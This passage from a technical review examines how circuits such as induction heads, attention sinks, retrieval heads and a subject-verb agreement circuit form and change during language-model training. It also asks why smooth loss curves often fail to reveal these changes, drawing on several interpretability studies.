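for small $\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$, and one whose effect grows with the square of the change adds ½. A higher $\lambda$ therefore means a more complex model, in the sense that fewer combinations of weights do equally well. In practice, the researchers estimate $\lambda$ by perturbing the weights at a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

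Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries between stages where the estimated coefficient briefly stopped changing. They then looked for changes in the model that matched the stages.

| Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which. |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position. The future induction circuit's heads begin to work on shared directions. |
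| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token scores rise in two first-layer heads. |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads, and in-context learning improves. |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change. |

Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later make up the circuit started to read from and write to the same parts of the running vector. This preparation began before the previous-token heads had formed, and it came before the attention patterns that researchers usually use to date the circuit.

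The stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is also unusual because the coefficient fell, which means that by this measure the model became simpler while it was building part of a new circuit. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be involved but leave the cause open. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses the same five stages to study individual heads and also labels these two stages by their previous-token and induction heads.

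The split is less sharp than the stage names suggest. Some first-layer heads already paid more attention to the previous token before step 6,500, and the scores of the two previous-token heads kept rising after step 8,500. The first part of the split also lasted only 2,000 steps, compared with 8,500 for the second, so its smaller change in loss is partly to be expected. Similar stages appeared in runs with other random seeds, so the order is unlikely to be a coincidence.

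The clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues offer an explanation for the delay. In those experiments, perfect attention to the previous token helped little without the rest of the circuit. If the same dependence holds in ordinary text, a head's score would rise for a time with little immediate fall in loss.

Estimating the coefficient at every checkpoint took around 200 hours on a high-end graphics card, which is a lot for such a small model. Researchers can use the coefficient to detect a change without first having a description of the circuit, but they still have to find out what is changing. The coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training isn't at one, so the estimates, though stable, rest on an extension of the theory.

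### Grokking

Grokking is the best-known example of a network making progress while its loss curve is flat. A small network learns to answer all its training examples correctly but fails on others of the same kind. After much more training on the same examples, it starts to answer the others correctly too.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this for modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network represents each number by waves of a few "key" frequencies and combines them with the identity

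$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers and $w$ is a frequency. Knowing the mechanism allowed them to define two progress measures:

- The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the network's output. It shows how well the general mechanism works by itself.
- The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the loss on the training examples. It shows how well the network could still do from memory.

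The network first memorised its examples. It then built the general mechanism while the ordinary training loss stayed nearly flat. During this period, the excluded loss rose because the network relied less on memory. The restricted loss began to improve before the ordinary held-out loss did. Held-out performance rose sharply only at the end of this gradual process, when the network removed much of what it had memorised.

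Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, tested how flat the training loss can be during such a change. The loss stayed at a positive level instead of approaching zero. A network can answer correctly and still have a positive loss, because the correct answer only has to score highest, while cross-entropy also depends on the network's confidence. Weight decay can limit that confidence by keeping the weights small.

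Twenty small networks were trained on addition modulo 31 and examined from update 4,500 to update 12,000, a window fixed before the runs were drawn. Throughout the window, every network answered all the training examples correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the network's internal features at each point in training, using only the training examples. This layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did, so the features were good enough to solve the task long before the network used them well. In one-layer transformers trained on larger versions of the problem, the training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100%.

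The experiments used an unusual update rule in which each step has a fixed length, however small the gradient. The weights can therefore keep moving even when doing so barely lowers the loss. This helps show that a model can keep learning while its loss is flat, but it may make this happen more often than it would in ordinary training.

Grokking is a limited guide to language-model pretraining because it involves training on repeated data. The network has already learned the answers to its training examples, so the training loss does not show further progress. The held-out loss would fall once that progress changed the network's answers. In a single pass over the data, the training loss follows the held-out loss, so a mechanism that improves predictions on new text has to lower both, although the drop may be small when averaged over all the text.

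Weight decay also has different effects in grokking and pretraining. In grokking, it favours the general mechanism over a memorised solution that fits every training example, and it acts over thousands of passes through the data. Developers use weight decay in pretraining too, but a model that sees each text once never reaches the stage where it has memorised the whole dataset and can't reduce its training loss further.

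Heavy repetition could bring the settings closer together. However, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes in its version of the quantization model that further passes over the same text add no new rare skills, so the amount of unique text limits what a language model can learn. If that assumption holds, repetition would widen the gap between training and held-out loss without leading to many late discoveries.

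The part of grokking most likely to carry over to pretraining is that a mechanism forms slowly before it improves predictions. This doesn't depend on repeated data. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a 2022 proof by Barak and colleagues that a network makes hidden progress while learning the odd-or-even task from a stream of fresh examples. This use of data is closer to pretraining, although the task is much simpler than predicting text.

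### Steady data and a sudden change

A sudden change in the training text could also cause a sudden rise in a circuit score. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found little sign of this for induction heads. They estimated how much each training sample influenced particular heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples often contained repetitive text such as LaTeX, XML or strings of the same few characters.

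The influential samples were spread evenly over training steps, although the induction score rose sharply. This finding applies only to a window around the heads' formation, because the researchers didn't compute influence for the rest of the run. Within that window, they replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later steps. Influential samples from each period helped induction heads form more than random samples did.

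Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation, with a sudden transition once the model has seen enough tokens. The even spread of useful examples suggests that the abruptness comes from the model's internal dynamics. When the effects of a circuit's parts multiply, as in the induction circuit, a steady supply of useful examples can produce a sudden improvement.

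Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a strict threshold in tokens. When they excluded a random 95% of samples from the weight updates, the induction score still rose noticeably. If the number of tokens alone determined the timing, progress through the remaining window should have been about twenty times slower. The number of updates probably matters as well, because a random 5% of a batch still moves the weights in roughly the right direction.

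The same study contains a more direct test of whether loss tracks the circuit. Chen and colleagues added artificial repetitive samples to the training data of four Pythia models. By the end of the training interval, the induction scores were 10% to 16% higher than in the unmodified runs. For the three models whose general performance they compared, loss on ordinary Wikipedia text followed nearly the same course with and without the additions. Closely matching loss curves are therefore weak evidence that two models' circuits are equally developed. The additions may still have affected loss, but by too little to see on that text.

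### What finer measurements recover

The simplest remedy for dilution is to measure the loss on a chosen subset of tokens. In the example with 3% of tokens, the loss on that subset falls by 0.5 nats, about 33 times the fall of 0.015 nats in the average over all tokens. The noise also grows because the average covers fewer tokens, but only by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{0.03} \approx 5.8$ if their losses vary independently. The ratio of the fall to the noise is therefore nearly six times as large.

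A circuit's improvement is larger relative to the background slope when loss is averaged only over the tokens the circuit helps predict. If loss on this subset is otherwise falling at the same rate as the overall average, a circuit that forms around step 2,000 could take about 2,200 steps to form and still double the slope. To double the slope of the overall average, it would have to form within 66 steps. However, it is hard to choose these tokens before knowing what the circuit does.

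| Measurement | What it can recover | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a chosen subset | A large gain on rare tokens | Someone has to choose the right subset. |
| Loss on each token | Gains in unexpected places, and losses that cancel them | Single tokens are noisy, and several skills may affect each one. |
| Loss by token and direction | Separate gains on the same token | The result depends on the directions, and the method needs many checkpoints. |
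| Loss of an altered model | A mechanism that the intact model doesn't yet use well | The most informative alterations require knowledge of the mechanism. |

Measuring loss on subsets of the data or on single tokens can reveal only changes in the model's predictions. Separating those changes by direction can reveal improvements and declines that cancel out, but not a part of the model that has no effect on any prediction. Researchers can find such a part by altering the model, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed frequencies and Hoogland and colleagues did when they perturbed the weights, or by scoring heads on measures such as prefix matching.

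## Attention heads that appear late, while the loss falls smoothly

Induction heads form while the loss is still falling fast. Other kinds of attention head appear tens of billions or even trillions of tokens later, when the curve is much flatter. An improvement should be easier to see on a flatter curve, so these heads are a good test of how much a loss curve reveals. Researchers have measured when three kinds appear: attention sinks, retrieval heads and function-vector heads. But those studies don't report the loss alongside the head counts, so the evidence that these heads appear without a visible change in the loss is mostly indirect.

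### Attention sinks in three models

Xu tested every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The paper reports 30 analyses, ten per model, but lists only 26 checkpoints, eight of them for OLMoE. Each model comes from a single training run.

At each checkpoint, Xu measured each head's selectivity for six possible targets in the artificial sequences, including the induction target, the previous token and the first token. The target with the highest selectivity determined the head's type, provided that the selectivity reached 30. In a sequence of 256 tokens, a selectivity of 30 for the first token means that its share of the head's attention is about

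$$\frac{30}{30+255} \approx 11\%$$

Some of the heads in the sink count may therefore fall well short of placing most of their attention on the first token.

| Tokens (billions) | Sinks in Pythia 1B | Sinks in OLMo 1B | Sinks in OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.9% | | |
| 20 to 23 | 29.7% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 52 | | 0% | |
| 80 | 46.1% | | |
| 104 to 117 | | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 to 300 | 57.8% | 70.3% | |
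| 419 | | | 50.8% |
| 838 | | | 69.9% |
| 1,350 to 1,677 | | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| 3,048 to 3,355 | | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| 5,117 | | | 75.8% |

The 29.7% for Pythia comes from adding up Xu's counts for individual layers.

In OLMo, three heads had passed the induction threshold by 23 billion tokens, but there were still no sinks at 52 billion. Sinks then rose from 19 of 256 heads at 117 billion tokens to 180 at 264 billion. OLMoE already had at least five induction heads at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, but sinks didn't make up half of its heads until 419 billion.

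Xu concludes that induction heads and sinks form in two separate transitions, 10 to 20 times apart in tokens. The separation seems real in these two models, but the ratio depends on which milestone marks each transition. More than 10% of OLMoE's heads were sinks by 41 billion tokens, only twice the token count of the first checkpoint with induction heads. In Pythia, the order is unclear because the first sinks and a group of at least three induction heads both appeared between the checkpoints at 1 and 6 billion tokens.

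The paper is also inconsistent about when OLMo's first sink formed. One passage places it in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, but the counts at 23 and 52 billion tokens are zero, and Xu reports that no sink ever reverted. A single early head wouldn't change when most sinks formed.

Xu describes the rise in OLMo as a discontinuous jump between adjacent published checkpoints. The two checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so the change could have taken a few hundred steps or nearly the whole interval. They also may not be adjacent, because Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) announces a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which would put 69 more between them.

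Even if OLMo's rise was spread evenly over the interval, its share of sinks grew by about 54 percentage points per doubling of tokens, compared with less than 27 points in any interval for OLMoE and about 11 for Pythia. Checkpoint spacing therefore does not fully explain the difference between the runs, but it remains unknown whether OLMo's change was sudden.

### Do OLMo and OLMoE share a training corpus?

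Xu attributes the difference between OLMo's steep rise and OLMoE's gradual one to architecture. The argument depends on both models having trained on the same data, which Xu identifies as DCLM, a collection of filtered web text. But Ai2's model card lists OLMo 1B's training data as Dolma 1.7, a different collection.

OLMoE trained mostly on web pages from DCLM, which make up 3,860 billion of the 4,060 billion tokens in its data, or 95% (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). The rest is code, scientific papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text, much of it from Dolma 1.7. DCLM and Dolma 1.7 both draw on the web archive Common Crawl but filter it differently. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7-7B* describes a quality classifier for Dolma 1.7 that was trained on about 25 gigabytes of text.

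OLMo and OLMoE therefore differ in their data as well as their architecture. Muennighoff and colleagues note this when they compare the two models' benchmark results, and add that several training settings differ. OLMoE also uses QK-norm, which rescales the queries and keys before the model compares them.

QK-norm is at least as plausible a cause as the mixture-of-experts design, because it acts directly on the match scores that become attention weights, whereas the experts replace only the MLP layers. Xu also says the mixture-of-experts design lowers the final share of sinks by about 10 percentage points, but the paper's figures, 80.9% and 75.8%, differ by only about 5.

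Xu also compares Pythia with OLMo to isolate the effect of the data, but this comparison has the same weakness. OLMo has twice as many heads and a context of 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048. The finding that most sinks came after the induction heads still holds, because it depends only on the order of events within each model. However, these comparisons don't establish why the three curves have different shapes.

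### Retrieval heads and function-vector heads

The late rise in retrieval heads comes well past the token count at which most Pythia-era training runs ended. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) examined 45 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B between 84 and 3,859 billion tokens. Bayram hid a sentence with a random five-character passphrase in a long passage from a book, then asked the model for the passphrase. A head counts as a retrieval head if, in more than 10% of trials, the token it attends to most when the answer is due is in the hidden sentence.

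The count stayed near 100 of the model's 1,024 heads until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold, to between 300 and 449. The checkpoints are about 86 billion tokens apart on average, so the timing of the rise is uncertain by at least that much. Bayram calls the rise abrupt but, with only one training run, does not claim a general law or a formal phase transition.

The retrieval mechanism may have formed before the rise. In the finished model, the same kind of test finds only 87 retrieval heads, yet the model recalls the passphrase every time. When Bayram removed those 87 heads, accuracy fell to zero, while removing 87 random heads had no effect. The 100 or so heads that existed before 2,014 billion tokens may therefore have been enough for the model to recall the passphrase. Recall accuracy at the earlier checkpoints would help show whether they were.

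The count is also unstable. It dropped to 112 at step 700,000, in the middle of the high plateau, and then recovered. The later fall from over 300 to 87 could be real, since the finished model is an average of three branches from a later stage of training. But a count that varies this much is weak evidence of when a circuit appeared.

One possible cause is that a head counts as a retrieval head only if it attends to the passphrase more than to any other token. A head that gives 40% of its attention to the first token and 30% to the passphrase doesn't count, but it would if its attention to the first token fell to 25%, even if its attention to the passphrase stayed the same. A change in attention sinks could therefore change how many heads are counted as retrieval heads without any change in retrieval.

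Function-vector heads develop more gradually. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* used prompts with ten worked examples of a task to measure them at eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

1. Record a head's average output on normal prompts for the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
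3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the recorded average.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector scores started to rise at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and were still rising at the end of training. This starting point is approximate because there were only eight checkpoints.

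Few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the prompt includes worked examples, began to improve when the induction heads appeared and then kept rising gradually. It showed no obvious jump when function-vector heads started to form, even though few-shot learning is the ability that depends most on them.

Barez and colleagues mention fact-recall circuits that form while measured factual knowledge is on a plateau, and these may be another late case. The loss can still fall while the score on a knowledge test is flat, because the right answer can become much more probable while a wrong one remains the most probable.

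### The loss over the same intervals

| Heads | Interval (billion tokens) | Evidence about the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks in OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 | Xu reports no loss values. Ai2 has released logs and checkpoints. |
| Sinks in OLMoE | 20 to 838 | Muennighoff and colleagues describe the curves for the whole run as very smooth, without major spikes. |
| Retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B | around 2,014 | Bayram reports no loss curve. Ai2 has released the log. |
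| Function-vector heads in Pythia | from 34 | The study reports no loss curve. The loss can be recomputed from public checkpoints. |

The description of OLMoE's curves is the closest thing to direct evidence, but it applies to a run of 5 trillion tokens. On a chart of that length, a bump lasting 20 billion tokens would take up 0.4% of the width. OLMoE's total training loss also includes two penalties on the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts, so any trace of the sinks should be sought in the cross-entropy term, $L_{\text{CE}}$:

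$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{balance}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{router}}$$

OLMo 1B is the best candidate for a worked overlay because its sink count changes so much within one interval. The head counts in the next table are Xu's measurements, but the losses are a projection, because neither the paper nor the model card gives measured values. The projection assumes a loss of 2.5 nats at 117 billion tokens and a smooth power law:

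$$L(t) = 2.5\left(\frac{t}{117}\right)^{-0.05}$$

Here $t$ is in billions of tokens. The exponent is within the range that Michaud and colleagues found for Pythia models.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Sink heads (of 256) | Projected loss (nats) | Fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 23 | 0 | 2.71 | |
| 25,000 | 52 | 0 | 2.60 | 0.11 |
| 56,000 | 117 | 19 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| 126,000 | 264 | 180 | 2.40 | 0.10 |
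| 644,000 | 1,350 | 207 | 2.21 | 0.19 |
| 1,454,000 | 3,048 | 207 | 2.12 | 0.09 |

On this smooth curve, the loss falls by about the same amount in each of the three intervals between 23 and 264 billion tokens, while the number of sinks rises by 0, 19 and 161. If the measured loss also fell by similar amounts, the overlay would show no sign of the sinks. A measured loss well below 2.40 nats at 264 billion tokens would suggest that something beyond the smooth trend had reduced it.

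The projection is too rough to detect a small effect. Exponents of 0.037 and 0.06, the ends of the range for Pythia, give projected losses of 2.43 and 2.38 nats at 264 billion tokens. Fitting the curve to OLMo's own loss before 117 billion tokens would narrow that range. The last value in the table is probably too high because Ai2 ended the run with an annealing phase on better data, which the power law does not include.

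The faster the sinks formed, the smaller the effect on loss that would show up in the training log. Around step 90,000, the projected loss falls by about 0.12 nats each time the number of steps grows by a factor of $e$. To double that slope, the sinks would have to lower the loss by about 0.1 nats in total if they formed over the whole 70,000 steps, but by only 0.007 nats if they formed within 5,000 steps.

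The most useful next step would be to count sinks at more checkpoints between steps 56,000 and 126,000 and to recompute the loss at each one.

OLMoE is a partial example of the opposite case, in which the loss probably changes but the share of sinks barely does. According to Ai2's *OLMoE-1B-7B-0924* (2024), its last checkpoint follows 23,842 steps of annealing. The share of sinks was 74.2% at 3,355 billion tokens and 75.8% after annealing. If the loss dropped as it usually does during annealing, changes in the number of sinks can't explain much of the drop.

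### Why these heads might leave little trace

A common explanation of attention sinks is that they let a head do nothing. Attention weights add up to one, so even when no token is relevant, the head still outputs a weighted average of value vectors. If it moves 90% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, its output shrinks to roughly a tenth of its previous size.

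The model benefits because the head adds less noise to the running vector. This could lower the loss very little, especially if later layers had already learned to compensate for the noise. Hundreds of heads could therefore change their attention patterns with little effect on the loss.

The test text may exaggerate how many heads are idle, because most heads have no function to perform on random tokens with one repeated pair. A head that specialises in closing brackets, for example, could look like a sink on this text and still be useful on computer code. Part of the rise in sinks may therefore come from heads becoming more specialised, which would lower the loss gradually as many separate functions develop.

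Idleness also can't fully explain the smooth loss. Xu's ablations in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* suggest that some future sinks mattered long before they had a sink's attention pattern. If those heads lost a useful function when they became sinks, other components must have taken it over for the loss to keep falling smoothly.

The loss probably falls smoothly while retrieval heads appear because few tokens in ordinary text depend on an exact detail from thousands of tokens earlier. Bayram tested this in the finished OLMo 2 7B by damaging the 30 strongest retrieval heads. In each head, Bayram zeroed 16 of the 128 query and key dimensions, chosen because they carry information about long distances. Recall of the passphrase fell from 100% to 88.5%, but perplexity on text without a passphrase rose only from 2.17 to 2.19, an increase in loss of 0.009 nats.

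That figure is a poor estimate of what the late retrieval heads contribute during training. The perplexity of 2.17 is far below the value of about 8 in the log of OLMo-7B-Twin-2T, so the test text was unusually easy to predict. The intervention also weakened only 30 heads, and did so in the finished model, while the late rise involved 200 or more.

In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same intervention reduced recall to 31% and raised perplexity by 10%, a loss increase of about 0.1 nats. At least in that model, the affected dimensions matter for more than rare long-range retrieval.

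*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy but had little effect on Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

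A head can have little effect on this difference and still affect the average loss. If a head lowers the loss by 0.02 nats at both the 50th and 500th tokens, removing it leaves the difference unchanged. The study therefore explains why one loss-based measure misses these heads, but their effect on the average loss has to be measured separately.

The slow growth of function-vector heads is a better reason to expect no visible mark on the loss curve. Suppose these heads lower the loss by 0.02 nats in total, spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from step 16,000 to step 143,000. They would lower it by about 0.009 nats each time the step count grows by a factor of $e$, compared with a background fall of about 0.12 nats. The curve would be slightly steeper throughout this period but would have no bump.

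### What might determine when sinks form

Sinks may form because they let heads do nothing, but that would not explain when they form. The timing may depend mainly on optimisation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that sinks appear only after enough effective training and are less pronounced in models trained with small learning rates.

A change in the learning rate probably didn't trigger the rise in OLMo 1B. Ai2 gives the model's peak learning rate as 0.0004 but describes the full schedule only for the 7B model. In that schedule, the learning rate warms up for 2,500 steps, then follows a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak over 3 trillion tokens. If the 1B model's schedule had the same shape, its learning rate fell only from 99.7% to 98.3% of the peak between 117 and 264 billion tokens, and the warm-up ended more than 100 billion tokens before that interval began.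 A long period at a high learning rate could still be necessary for sinks to form.

The number of updates alone doesn't explain the timing either. Sinks made up 10% of heads by step 3,000 in Pythia and by step 10,000 in OLMoE, but not until after step 56,000 in OLMo.

The optimiser's other settings are harder to rule out. OLMo 1B used AdamW, which scales the update to each weight roughly as follows:

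$$\Delta w \propto \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Ai2 set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, which makes the update for a weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ only 9% as large as it would be with a negligible $\epsilon$. If the weights that produce sinks have gradients this small, the setting could have delayed the sinks considerably. This is speculative, but Muennighoff and colleagues experimented with $\epsilon$ when they developed OLMoE, so it is worth checking whether the two runs used different values.

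The distribution of sinks across layers may be a better clue. None of the three models ever had a sink in its first two layers. Xu suggests that a sink is useful only after earlier layers have mixed information from several tokens. The first layer may also have a simpler obstacle, since a token's initial vector is the same wherever the token occurs, which gives a head little to identify the first position by. Later layers can identify the first token because it could attend only to itself.

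In OLMo at 117 billion tokens, all 19 sinks were in layers 3 to 5, counting from zero. By 264 billion tokens, 130 of the 160 heads in layers 6 to 15 had also become sinks. All these heads read the same running vector at the first position, so one change to that vector in an earlier layer could have made it an easy match for many of them at once. The attention patterns would then change together without a comparable improvement in the model's predictions. A change in layers 3 to 5 can't explain everything, though, because 11 of the 16 heads in layer 2, which runs earlier, became sinks in the same interval.

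## What changes after a circuit has formed

In Xu's three models, heads that became attention sinks stayed that way, but some of the first induction heads later lost the induction pattern while other heads developed it. Studies of other circuits have found similar changes, including circuits that shrink and one that is replaced by a different mechanism. The loss usually keeps falling during this part of training, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee that a circuit is improving or that the model still uses it.

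### How much of the induction circuit survives

Tracking the final induction heads back through training can't reveal heads that dropped out along the way. Xu therefore tested every head afresh at each checkpoint, with the usual selectivity threshold of 50. The comparison is between the set $A$ at the first checkpoint where any head passed and the set $B$ at the end of training. Their Jaccard overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

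$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap was 0.33 in both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

An overlap of a third doesn't mean that a third of the early heads survived. The text doesn't give both sets in full, but these counts fit the published figures:

| Model | First set | Final set | In both | Overlap |
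|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

If they are right, two of Pythia's five early heads lasted and made up most of the final circuit. OLMo's only early head lasted and two more joined it, so the same 0.33 reflects replacement in Pythia and growth in OLMo.

Some of the changes were large. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165. The evidence from OLMo is weaker, since one of the heads that emerged late only reached 56. Xu reports that OLMo lost none of its early heads, but other figures in the paper imply that at least one of the three heads that had passed the threshold by 23 billion tokens later dropped out, because the three final heads didn't all pass it until the last checkpoint.

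Membership in a group of heads can change much more than the group's size. The number of OLMoE heads that attend mainly to their own position rose from 37 to 44, as 22 heads left the group and 29 joined.

### Heads that retire and heads that change jobs

A head can lose its induction pattern and still contribute to induction. Xu tested which heads did by zeroing them at formation and again at the end of training, and measuring accuracy on the artificial sequences. The $z$ scores compare the final result with that of zeroing random heads from the same layers.

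| Model | Heads removed | Change at formation (points) | Change at the end (points) | $z$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | three early heads that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B | the final circuit | | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE | all early heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 | below 0 |
| OLMoE | L6·H1, which became a duplicate-token head | | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE | L10·H2, which became a sink | | −0.3 | −1.1 |
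| OLMoE | L3·H15, always a duplicate-token head | | −3.2 | −5.6 |

The heads that turned into sinks no longer mattered for induction, but L6·H1 still did after it turned into a duplicate-token head. Xu attributes this to a change in L6·H1's role within the circuit. A duplicate-token head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token, and a later head could use that position to find the token after it. L3·H15 supports this explanation because it never had an induction pattern, yet removing it did as much damage as removing L6·H1. A test that checks only for the final copying pattern would miss both heads.

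Accuracy at the end of training was about 4% to 5%, so a fall of 3.1 points means about 62 fewer correct answers out of 2,000. The separate effects of L6·H1 and L3·H15 add up to more than the baseline accuracy. Many of the same answers must therefore depend on both heads, as one would expect if the heads were two steps in a chain.

The comparison between the two outcomes is less certain. L10·H2 had a selectivity of only 59 at formation, compared with 156 for L6·H1, and Xu doesn't report the effect of removing it at that point, so it may never have mattered much. Only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, and each model comes from a single run. Xu used between four and eight random sets per test, and Pythia's $z$ of −2.9 would be significant at the conventional 5% level with eight sets but not with four.

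The formation figures also imply a later drop in accuracy that the paper doesn't discuss. Removing heads can't lower accuracy by more than the model had, so both models must have scored at least 10% when the circuit formed. By the end they had lost at least half of that accuracy. The circuit may have become worse at copying, or the models may have learned that a single earlier occurrence among random tokens is weak evidence about what comes next. The second explanation would fit a falling loss on ordinary text, where a better model can use more evidence than one repeated pair.

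### The same algorithm with different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It found the circuits broadly consistent, but it also found turnover among individual heads. After about 4 billion tokens of training, one head in Pythia 160M began copying the right name in sentences like the Anna and Tom example, then suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week lost that function just as another head became better at it. Performance on the tasks mostly held steady.

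What stayed the same was the sequence of steps. For the name task, Tigges and colleagues worked out the finished model's procedure:

1. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. A last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one.

At each checkpoint, researchers identified the attention heads doing each job and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through them. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically after the circuit formed.

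This measure tracks roles rather than the particular heads that Xu's overlap tracks. If one head takes over another's role, the overlap falls, but the share that passes through the role can stay the same.

The study also measured overlap between circuits, but it gave recent checkpoints much more weight than distant ones, so a circuit that drifts slowly can still score well. If 2% of the components were permanently replaced between each checkpoint and the next, neighbouring circuits would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.96, but only 36% of the original components would remain after 50 checkpoints. High stability from one checkpoint to the next is therefore compatible with Xu's low overlap between the beginning and the end.

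Larger models had more stable circuits, though components of the circuit for gendered pronouns still changed substantially late in training. Circuits also weren't always similar across model sizes, since Pythia 160M did the name task without the duplicate-token heads that larger models used. The direct test of a stable algorithm covers one task in one model family, and with shares of just over 50%, other routes may also contribute. The test doesn't establish that OLMoE kept the same induction algorithm. If L6·H1 did move from copying to finding duplicates, the roles within that circuit changed as well as the heads.

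### Learned first, concentrated later

A circuit can also shrink after the model has learned the behaviour. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed how Pythia models make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They studied Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M with different random seeds.

At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the sentence pairs right. By step 2,000, the median for the smaller models was 96.9%, and Pythia 1B reached 99.0%. Accuracy then fell slightly, to 91.7% and 94.8% respectively at the end of training.

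To measure the mechanism, Yao and colleagues defined the agreement gap $G$ as the average log of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. They ranked the neurons, the individual units of the MLP layers, by their apparent contribution at the subject's position, and intervened on the top ones in two ways:

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{opposite}}}$$

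To test necessity, they replaced the neurons' activity with its average. To test sufficiency, they swapped in the activity from the matching sentence with the opposite number ("The key to the cabinet"), for which the intact model has the gap $G_{\text{opposite}}$. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, the gap is 3.48 for one sentence and −3.48 for the other, so a set of neurons is 50% sufficient if swapping its activity brings the gap to zero. The table gives the smallest set that reached 50% on both measures. The medians in the second row exclude two outlier seeds.

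| Run | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia 410M, median of eight seeds | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Pythia 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

The attention heads also changed. In Pythia 1B, head L15·H7 carried most of the information about grammatical number to the verb at step 2,000, scoring 49% on the weaker of the two measures. By the end of training, its score had fallen to 4%, and L13·H7 had reached 67%. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller models. Many of the same neurons stayed important, but in Pythia 1B they gradually switched from one head's route to the other's.

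Most of the shrinkage happened before step 18,000, while the loss was still falling at a fair rate. The neuron counts are estimates for one position in the sentence. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the count for Pythia 1B rose again at the end, possibly because more of the computation had moved to neurons near the verb. The trend is still unlikely to be a quirk of one run, because the count ended far below its step 2,000 level in all eight ordinary seeds.

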